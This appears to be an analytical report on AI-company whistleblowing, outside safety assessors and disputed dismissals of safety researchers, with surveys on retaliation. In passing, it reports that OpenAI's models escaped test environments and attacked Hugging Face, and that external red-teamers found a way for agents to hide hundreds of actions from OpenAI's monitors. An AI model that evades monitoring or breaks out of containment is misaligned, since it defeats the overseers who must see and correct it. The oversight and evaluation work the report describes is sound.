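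That same month The Washington Post reported a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal regulators and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, and it published its whistleblowing policy a few months later. The allegation and the denial could both be true if lawyers had drafted the terms broadly without regulators in mind. Even so, an employee reading such a contract alone would have had reason to hesitate before contacting a regulator.

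On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 of them from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter entitled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They asked companies to do four things:

1. Neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not punish such criticism by withholding vested money.
2. Provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
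3. Support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. Not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline. The fourth request is much harder for a company to accept than the others, because it would let an employee decide when the other processes have failed and secrecy may end. The third request avoids that difficulty by protecting trade secrets, but it is little help to someone who thinks the secret itself is the danger, such as a researcher who objects to an unpublished architecture.

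### Third-party assessors

An assessor can read secrets without publishing them, which might satisfy both the company and the worried researcher. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has done this with increasing access. When it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR could therefore judge whether the missing text concealed a problem. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in providing non-public information, and all four allowed more editorial independence than in earlier work of this kind.

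OpenAI and METR again had trouble agreeing on terms after OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 and OpenAI asked METR to investigate. The Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times says that the scope of the investigation caused friction inside OpenAI. Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed along with Balesni, said he had argued that METR would not see enough. METR at first had two days on the premises, and OpenAI invited it back twice when the data proved too limited.

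In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit organisation, each sent one researcher to attack OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The two organisations had agreed not to disclose those redactions independently. METR later said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

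OpenAI had a good reason to withhold some of this, because a detailed account of how to evade a monitor helps attackers until someone fixes the fault. OpenAI said it had patched the faults affecting its production safeguards, but the assessors had not verified the fixes. A reader of the summary could not tell whether a redaction hid a method of attack or an embarrassing result. Under this arrangement, outsiders could raise an objection with the company, but the company controlled whether it went further.

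Anthropic announced different terms for the outside evaluator METR in October 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot publish all safety-relevant information, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives METR "employee-like access" and lets it publish its conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, another Reuters report, says the access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was removed. METR also said it would openly describe the limits on its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

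These terms do not apply to all of Anthropic's assessors. The company is setting up three tiers of assessor, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, started in the lowest tier.

The exclusion of architecture matters most for the dispute over monitoring. Anthropic told its staff that architecture had a high risk of leaking, which is plausible, since a competitor could use a good design immediately. But the researchers who feared unreadable models wanted outsiders to examine architecture. METR can measure how much of its reasoning a model writes down. Without knowing the design, METR may find it harder to judge whether the next model will write down less.

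In September, Altman had promised assessors "employee-like access" to OpenAI as well. In November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI offered access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished models, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on site, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months.

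UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research let it withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything merely because it was unfavourable. That rules out using the permitted reasons as a pretext, but someone would need to see the withheld material to check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

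| Arrangement in 2026 | Assessors | Main limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pilot, July to August | One each from METR and Redwood Research | Escorted on site, using company devices that stayed there | Broad summary; assessors could not independently disclose redactions |
| Anthropic and METR, October | Six | No customer data, legally privileged information or architecture | METR's own findings; it can dispute redactions publicly |
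| OpenAI and Apollo Research, November | Six | Agreed questions, models and periods; staff contacts chosen by OpenAI | Apollo's own conclusions; OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI's choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made a similar criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. If someone not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

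A short list of contacts can easily miss the people who know about a problem. Suppose 40 people work on a system, two of them know of a serious fault, and the company approves five contacts without knowing about the fault. The chance that the list includes either of the two is only about 24 per cent. The assessors can ask to speak to others, as OpenAI pointed out in its reply, but they have to know whom to ask for. The company would soon learn of any employee who approached them unprompted.

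A list also protects staff, since an employee on it cannot easily be accused of unauthorised contact. Korbak wanted clear rules for talking to assessors. In October, METR proposed that companies allow private staff interviews. This would still protect staff from that accusation and would keep managers from following the conversation, but it would also make leaks harder to trace.

### The case for restriction

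AI companies have lost secrets to their own staff and to hackers. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account while he worked secretly with Chinese technology firms. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI told its employees and its board but not the public or the police, because it believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government.

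Messaging systems remained a weakness. In July 2026 the security company Hacktron found a way into OpenAI's systems that could have let it read employees' Slack messages. Assessors are also targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to publicly available models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. AI companies also worry that assessors will take what they learn to a competitor.

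Need-to-know rules reduce these risks unevenly. The hacker who read OpenAI's discussions would have found less if staff had shared fewer technical details there. Such rules give less protection against an insider like Ding, whose job already gives him access to valuable files. A rival wants weights, architectures and training methods, whereas an engineer worried about safety often needs to know about failed tests, incidents and gaps in monitoring. A company can share much of this safety information without revealing what a rival wants. The two overlap when the design causes the danger, or when describing a gap would help someone exploit it.

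### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees told top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so the models could be released on time, and the company added no safeguards. This account comes from *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story reprinted by DT Next. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, dates the original to 29 September.

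The reporters saw messages between the employees and the executives, so the exchange is better documented than most anonymous complaints. The claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the employees' word. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company took all safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but the story quotes no denial of the exchange. The newspaper disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over copyright. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty members of Congress later complained that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned the warnings.

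OpenAI's own investigation partly supports the employees. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several signs in the preceding weeks that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments. These signs were separate from the emails, but better monitoring should catch signs like them. In October OpenAI said that its new monitors, when run on the records of the attack, raised an alarm more than 30 hours ahead. This was easier than detecting an attack as it happens, because the engineers already knew what had happened, and an alarm helps only if somebody responds.

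The two employees had completed all four steps of an objection: they knew about the gap, understood the danger, agreed with each other and reached people who could act. Compartmentalisation did not stop them, and giving more staff access to the test records would not by itself have changed the executives' answer. The reply shows that executives heard the warning and put the schedule first, although the headline says that OpenAI ignored the employees. Ralph Bard had a similar experience in 1945, when Truman listened to him and kept to the plan.

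The decision may have been harder than it looks in hindsight. Executives at a large AI company must receive many warnings, and nobody outside knows how many earlier ones had proved groundless. But other employees told the newspaper that colleagues had raised concerns about testing for months and that managers had dismissed them or acted too slowly. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, though no court has tested that claim.

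An outside assessor might have made the same warning harder to overrule, since a published finding can involve customers, regulators and the board. The pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring began only after the attack, and its terms would have let the company redact the finding. The executives did become more willing to listen. In late September, OpenAI said it would withhold its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns that its own researchers had raised.

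## Case reports: dismissals of staff who raised concerns at AI companies

In the week that OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra became public, the company dismissed three safety researchers. They had been urging it to keep its models' reasoning readable and to let outsiders see more of its work. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, and the researchers called that explanation a pretext. Google and OpenAI had faced similar disputes over earlier dismissals.

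A fair comparison of these cases requires asking the same questions about each. What did the employee object to, and who heard the objection? How soon did the dismissal follow, what reason did the employer give, and how does the employee respond to it? Can anyone else confirm either account? Did colleagues do the same thing and keep their jobs? Usually only the employer has the records to answer the last question.

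A dismissal soon after an employee raises a concern is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems. If she raises a concern once a month, even a dismissal for an unrelated reason will come, on average, about two weeks after the last one.

### Google, 2020 to 2022

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020 Gebru and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from their training text. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google staff. She set conditions and said she would agree a leaving date if Google could not meet them. She also criticised the company's treatment of women and minority staff in an email to an internal mailing list. Within days, Google told her that parts of that email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager and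 that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, though Gebru says she never resigned.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said Timnit Gebru had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored relevant research. Colleagues responded with internal figures suggesting that reviewers often had a day's notice or less. The figures are good evidence that Google enforced the deadline selectively, but they are more relevant to the order to withdraw the paper than to her removal. Google might have parted with any manager who set conditions and offered to leave.

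Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. In January 2021 Google locked her account, saying its systems had detected thousands of files going to several outside accounts. According to press reports, she had been using a program to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. About five weeks later Google dismissed her for taking confidential documents and other employees' private data. If both accounts are right, she broke Google's rules to document her complaint. Google had a legitimate interest in protecting its employees' private data whatever her purpose, but nobody outside the company knows how it treats staff who copy as many files for other reasons.

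In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that LaMDA, the company's experimental chatbot, was sentient. He put his case to executives in April, and they rejected it. He then spoke to outsiders, and Google put him on paid leave in June. He published transcripts of his conversations with LaMDA, and in July Google dismissed him for persistently breaking its employment and data security rules. Of the three Google cases, his gives the least support to a claim of silencing. People with the power to act had heard his objection, and the published transcripts leave little doubt that he disclosed product information, which he continued to do after Google put him on leave.

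### Aschenbrenner and Izmailov

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. Most public details of the dismissal come from an interview he gave Dwarkesh Patel that June. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) cautioned that these were the details "at least according to Leopold".

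By Aschenbrenner's account, he wrote a memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI was badly protected against foreign spies stealing its model weights or most important methods. He shared it with colleagues and some of the company's leaders. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he also sent it to a couple of board members. He said the leaders were unhappy that he had gone to the board, and that human resources gave him a formal warning.

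The alleged leak concerned another document, which set out ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Aschenbrenner had sent it to three outside researchers for comment. He said that this was normal at OpenAI and that he had checked the document for sensitive material before sharing it. When he asked what was confidential in it, managers pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the line was harmless because the company had already announced a four-year plan for his team's work.

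His most important claim is that managers told him the memo was the reason they were dismissing him instead of giving him a warning. If they did, he would have kept his job after the same breach had he not gone to the board. This is usually the hardest point to establish. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and she disputed his description of the company's security.

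Aschenbrenner's dismissal may have had other reasons. He said that managers also accused him of not being forthcoming with investigators, which can make a company distrust an employee even when the original breach was minor. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the dismissals followed an internal power struggle and calls Aschenbrenner an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the attempt to remove Sam Altman. If Aschenbrenner was dismissed for being on the losing side, the leak was a pretext, but the purpose was not to silence a security concern.

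OpenAI later tightened its security against foreign spies, so Aschenbrenner's worry seems to have been reasonable. This is little evidence of why he lost his job, because a company might act on a sound warning whether it dismissed the employee for giving it or for an unrelated breach.

Much less is known about Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI dismissed at the same time over the same alleged leaking. The Decoder reported that he worked on reasoning and had spent some time on the safety team. There is no public record of any objection he raised or of what he allegedly leaked. Those who count him as a dismissed critic are inferring it from who he worked with and when he was dismissed.

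### What Balesni, Korbak and Wang had objected to

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 had raised different concerns. Before joining the company, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a 2025 paper which argued that developers should keep models writing out their reasoning so that people can monitor it. Their co-authors included Jasmine Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI staff relied on models' written reasoning when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

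Balesni objected to designs that would make this reasoning harder to inspect. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote the outside proposal that Balesni had posted on Slack. By August, Balesni and his colleagues had written their own proposal. According to the Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, Balesni said he had shared it with Greenblatt after removing company secrets, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it.

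Korbak, who had pressed for wider access for METR, was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation of the attack. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the records. Korbak said he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, thought AI development was moving too fast. In July she signed an open letter calling for a slowdown. More than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed it, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report. The three researchers say she had coined the term "pacing" for this kind of slowdown.

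All three had therefore voiced their concerns openly, and two had found allies and reached people with influence. OpenAI dismissed them within about three months of these events. In those months it was also dealing with the attack, the investigation and a leak, any of which could explain the timing.

### The leak inquiry

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused". He also said he was worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor.

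Within weeks OpenAI announced an internal investigation into the leak. Its security staff called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see Signal chats with him. On the phones, the investigators found that some of the researchers had set messages in these chats to delete automatically after a chosen time. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

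Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information and says he never shares such information with reporters. The three deny being the article's source or sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. If all four are telling the truth, the inquiry began with the wrong suspect, but it could still have found breaches of other rules.

Balesni and Korbak say that OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages as a reason for their dismissals. Korbak called the disappearing-message setting a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. OpenAI replied that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

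Disappearing messages are stronger evidence of leaking when few innocent people use them. Suppose investigators think there is a 10 per cent chance that a researcher leaked, and that 90 per cent of leakers would use disappearing messages. If 60 per cent of innocent researchers also use them, finding them raises the chance of guilt only to about 14 per cent. If just 10 per cent of innocent researchers do, the chance rises to 50 per cent. OpenAI could find out how common the practice was among its staff, but it has published nothing about this.

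Because the messages disappear, OpenAI also cannot recover what the researchers wrote, and the researchers cannot use the messages to clear themselves. A company can fairly forbid unapproved apps for confidential work, since it may later need to check who said what. But if OpenAI knew that staff were using Signal with outside assessors and did nothing until a leak, enforcing the rule against these three would look selective.

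### What each of the three was told

OpenAI's security staff were asking all three about the same outsider, but the researchers came away with different reasons for their dismissal.

Korbak said the company told him he had breached its trust by dealing with a third party through unsanctioned channels. In Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, he adds that OpenAI's head of safety told him this in a meeting, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said he got nothing in writing and no details of what he had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. This answers a charge of talking to METR at all, but it is a weaker answer to a charge of using unsanctioned channels.

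Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He invited the company to put any specific concerns in writing and predicted that it would not, "because our firing was pretextual".

Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. She said she had asked for that access to be removed nearly a year earlier, but the IT staff had not done so. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it immediately and did not share its contents with anyone else.

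OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which seems to contradict the reason Wang says she was given. Both could be true if OpenAI accepted that she had permission to use the inbox but objected to which messages she opened, how often, or what she did afterwards. An access log would show how often she opened the inbox and whether September's message was an exception. If her account is complete, OpenAI dismissed someone who had reported her own mistake, and other employees might now hesitate to report theirs.

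Her case also raises doubt about the purpose of the search, because an inquiry into a leak about model design ended with her dismissal over an inbox she had used for recruiting. The public facts don't show whether investigators came across a second problem by chance or were looking for anything that would count against her, as an employer who wanted to remove a critic would.

### What OpenAI has said

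In its first statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled information outside company procedures. CBS News also reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, relaying the Wall Street Journal's first report of 1 October, says that OpenAI accused them of, among other things, passing material to an outside safety organisation. The reports named neither the organisation nor the material.

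On 8 October the researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time", and that board members and senior executives knew of their contact with outsiders. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with those elsewhere.

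Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces OpenAI's response of 9 October. The company said it had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but would not discuss individual cases further. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, was extremely forgiving of mistakes made in good faith, and agreed that monitoring was important. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

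The claim of repeated violations matters because dismissal for a single slip would look harsh. It is almost impossible to assess because OpenAI has not said what the violations were, when they happened, or whether it warned anyone after the first. If managers had warned Korbak in August about using Signal and he had carried on, he would have a much weaker complaint. But if investigators found all the violations together in September by searching his phone, "repeated" would mostly reflect how far back they looked.

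OpenAI's public reason for the dismissals, mishandled information and lost trust, changed little in the first nine days of October and was too general to be inconsistent. The company did not link the dismissals to contact with METR in what it told Fortune, but Korbak says his contact with METR was the only reason he heard. Both could be true if managers spoke imprecisely in his meeting, or if the company later avoided giving a reason that would have sounded bad after it had promised assessors more access.

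An employer can have honest reasons for saying little publicly about a dismissal, including privacy, the risk of a lawsuit and the need to avoid describing the secret it says someone disclosed. Those reasons apply less to what it tells the dismissed employees. OpenAI could have given each of them a written list of breaches without publishing it. All three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and OpenAI has not disputed this in its public replies.

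### What others can confirm

Most of the people who could confirm or dispute these accounts have said nothing or have a stake in the outcome. METR, which has since hired Greenblatt, declined to comment on the dismissals. Both METR and Redwood Research said they take confidentiality seriously. The board members and executives who, according to the letter, knew about the contacts have not publicly confirmed or denied this. If OpenAI authorised Balesni to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, there may be an email recording that permission and its limits, which would be stronger evidence than anything either side has published.

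Some of the public evidence favours OpenAI. Balesni wrote his proposal with colleagues, and no report says that OpenAI dismissed them. Pachocki publicly voiced much the same worry. Hundreds of other people in the industry signed the same letter as Wang. Holding these opinions was evidently not enough to get someone dismissed from OpenAI. The three differed from the others in their contact with outsiders or, in Wang's case, the inbox.

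Retaliation is still possible, because an employer may tolerate an objection in its own Slack channels but punish the person who takes it to someone independent, even with permission. In its defence, OpenAI said that many of its researchers work with outside safety organisations. If some of them also used Signal, or sent drafts with the secrets removed, and kept their jobs, that would be evidence of selective enforcement. If none did, OpenAI's account would be much stronger.

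Aschenbrenner also said that he had followed OpenAI's norms when he removed sensitive material from a draft and sent it to outside researchers for comment. After his dismissal became public in 2024, OpenAI's researchers had reason to know that this could get them fired, which makes it harder for Balesni to say that he was surprised. But OpenAI had more than two years to tell staff exactly what they could share and how. Korbak's call for clear rules suggests that it had not done so to his satisfaction.

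The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, so this did not happen, although its agreements with assessors left it considerable control. The researchers also said that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. Their account is second-hand and they have an obvious interest in it, but it is plausible. Wang wrote that anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". If colleagues believe her, they will be deterred from doing either, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

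### Congress and the courts

AI companies "alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents", according to the subtitle of Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. The twenty House Democrats who complained about OpenAI's silence on the earlier warnings also asked about the dismissals in the same letter, dated 29 October and led by Greg Casar of Texas. They sent Altman 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. Constantin reports that they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and wanted it to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

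The letter described the three researchers as "apparent whistleblowers" who had lost their jobs for sharing information with an outside safety group. That description assumes much of what is in dispute, since the researchers deny sharing anything confidential.

Unlike a subpoena, a letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to answer. Casar had already complained about OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to his questions on security incidents. A statement from his office quotes him telling both companies that their "unwillingness" to provide information was "deeply concerning". By mid-November, no answer from OpenAI to the October letter had become public, nor had any legal claim by the three researchers or any independent finding about their dismissal.

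*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (L.A. Times, 2026) describes the state's lawsuit as being about testing dangerous models without proper safeguards. If the suit proceeds, the state may obtain internal messages about how managers received warnings. These could show what managers thought of the three researchers, but a court would not need to decide why OpenAI dismissed them.

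### Two dismissals with no alleged leak

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, who had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic text. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that she had told colleagues the feature could harm users, and that OpenAI's measures to keep it from teenagers and to block child-exploitation material were inadequate. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation absolutely false, and OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

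Unlike with a leak inquiry, an employer does not usually choose when a colleague complains or about whom. A complaint is therefore less likely to be a pretext for dismissal, unless managers encouraged it or treated it more seriously than others. To judge this, an outsider would need to see the complaint, the investigation and the outcome of comparable complaints about executives who had supported the feature, none of which is public.

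Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, an American company that makes humanoid robots. In November 2025 he sued the company in a federal court in California. He alleges he warned the chief executive and the chief engineer that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges the company weakened a safety plan it had shown to investors. Figure had dismissed him in September, days after what he describes as his most direct and best-documented complaints.

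Gruendel says Figure told him it was dismissing him because of a change in business direction. After he sued, the company said it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims were false. If he is right about what Figure told him, its reason changed, which usually counts against an employer. But managers sometimes give a vague reason to spare an employee's feelings, then have to give the real one in court. Appraisals written before his complaints would help show which explanation is right. A court can order Figure to produce them, which is an advantage Gruendel has over the OpenAI researchers.

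These cases exclude people who left voluntarily, although companies also lose critics that way. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI who announced their departures in one week in February 2026. One of them, the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, published a two-page letter setting out his worries.

### Leak dismissals with no known objection

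AI companies also dismiss people for leaks when there is no sign that they had criticised anything. Meta dismissed about 20 employees in February 2025 for sharing confidential information outside the company, and said it expected to dismiss more. It said leaking breached its policies whatever the employee's intention. A year later, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information to bet on prediction markets.

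Companies can also apply confidentiality rules to trivial disclosures. In February 2025 Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at xAI, posted his personal ranking of AI models for coding, which included the company's unreleased Grok 3. He said xAI told him that the model's existence was confidential and that he had to delete the post or lose his job. Elon Musk had already talked about the model publicly. De Kraker resigned. His opinion of Grok 3 was unflattering, so xAI may also have disliked the criticism.

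These cases make it more believable that OpenAI would dismiss a non-critic for a serious leak. They are weaker evidence that it would dismiss one for what Balesni and Korbak did. Betting on secrets for personal gain, or passing them to reporters, is very different from discussing a safety proposal with a researcher whom the employer has already let into its building. Meta did not name the people it dismissed, and some of them may have been critics too.

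Employers also disagree about how much an alleged breach matters. In January 2026 Mira Murati, head of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, told staff that the company had dismissed Barret Zoph, one of its co-founders. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then announced it was hiring him and two colleagues. Wired cited a person close to Thinking Machines who alleged that Zoph had shared confidential information with competitors, but it could not verify the claim. An OpenAI executive told staff that the company did not share Murati's concerns about him. OpenAI had an interest in believing Zoph, much as Groves had an interest in trusting Oppenheimer. OpenAI may also have had good reasons to believe him, but someone accused of disclosing secrets is in a better position when a powerful employer wants his work.

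### Explanations that remain open

The public evidence rules out few explanations, but it makes some more likely than others. Lemoine's disclosures were serious and deliberate enough to explain his dismissal on their own. Gebru's removal had more to do with her objections, since the dispute began when Google demanded that she withdraw her paper. If Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal meeting is accurate, the most likely explanation is a mixed motive. OpenAI's unpublished evidence could show whether Balesni and Korbak were dismissed for a serious breach or on a pretext. Wang's case depends largely on how she used the inbox.

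| Person and employer | Concern, and time before removal | Employer's ground | Treatment of others | Explanations still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, Google | Risks of language models, treatment of staff; days | Accepted a resignation; improper email | Reviewers often had little notice of other papers | Reaction to her conditions, selective enforcement, mixed motive |
| Mitchell, Google | Treatment of Gebru; under three months | Took confidential files | Unknown | Serious breach, selective enforcement, mixed motive |
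| Lemoine, Google | Possible sentience of LaMDA; about three months | Disclosed product information | Unknown | Serious breach; mixed motive less likely |
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Weak security; months | Leaked a planning document | He says sharing drafts was normal | Serious breach, pretext, selective enforcement, mixed motive, mistake about what was confidential |
| Izmailov, OpenAI | None known | Alleged leak | Unknown | Too little evidence to exclude any |
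| Balesni, OpenAI | Designs that hide reasoning; one to two months | Mishandled information, repeatedly | Co-authors apparently stayed; their outside contacts are unknown | Serious breach, pretext, selective enforcement, mixed motive, mistake about what he shared |
| Korbak, OpenAI | Too little access for METR; about two months | Mishandled information, repeatedly | He says disappearing messages were common | Serious breach, pretext, selective enforcement, mixed motive, mistake about his role |
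| Wang, OpenAI | Pace of development; about three months | Mishandled information; she says OpenAI cited an executive's email | Unknown | Serious breach, pretext, selective enforcement, mixed motive, mistake about an accident |
| Beiermeister, OpenAI | "Adult mode"; exact interval unknown | Sex discrimination | Unknown | Serious misconduct, pretext, mixed motive, mistake |
| Gruendel, Figure AI | Dangerous robots; days | Poor performance; he says it first cited business direction | Unknown | Poor performance, pretext, mixed motive |

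## Surveys and field studies: how often reporting is punished, and what follows

The dismissals at Google, OpenAI and Figure AI became public because somebody disputed them, so cases like these cannot show how many employees report a problem and keep their jobs, or how many see one and say nothing. Larger samples can show this, but most depend on employees' own accounts of why their employers treated them badly.

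### Employees who expose corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined all reported frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find who had detected them. Employees exposed about 18 per cent of the 216 cases. An earlier version (2007) put the employees' share at 19 per cent, ahead of industry regulators (16 per cent), the media and auditors (14 per cent each) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (6 per cent).

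According to the finance magazine CFO, in 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that the company had responded by firing them, pushing them into resigning or significantly changing their duties. This figure comes from about 40 people at most and leaves out everyone who stayed anonymous. The sample also includes only frauds that became public, so it would miss an accountant whose warning led her company to correct its books quietly, whether the company thanked her or dismissed her.

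CFO also reports that the employees' share of detections fell from 21 to 16 per cent after a 2002 law gave whistleblowers more protection. With only about 200 cases, a difference of five points could easily be due to chance. Financial rewards seem to have made more difference than protection. The 2007 version found that rewards for exposing frauds against the government influenced detection without producing more frivolous lawsuits.

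### Federal employees

The US Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) hears appeals from federal employees and surveys them every few years. MSPB's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) compares a 1992 survey of 13,432 people with a 2010 survey of about 42,000. The response rates were 64 and 58 per cent.

In 2010, 11.1 per cent of respondents said that in the past 12 months they had personally observed, or obtained direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity involving their agency. About a third of them did not report it. Of those who did, 43 per cent said others had identified them as the source. MSPB asked whether they had "personally experienced some type of reprisal or threat of reprisal by management" for reporting, and 36.2 per cent said yes, compared with 36.9 per cent in 1992.

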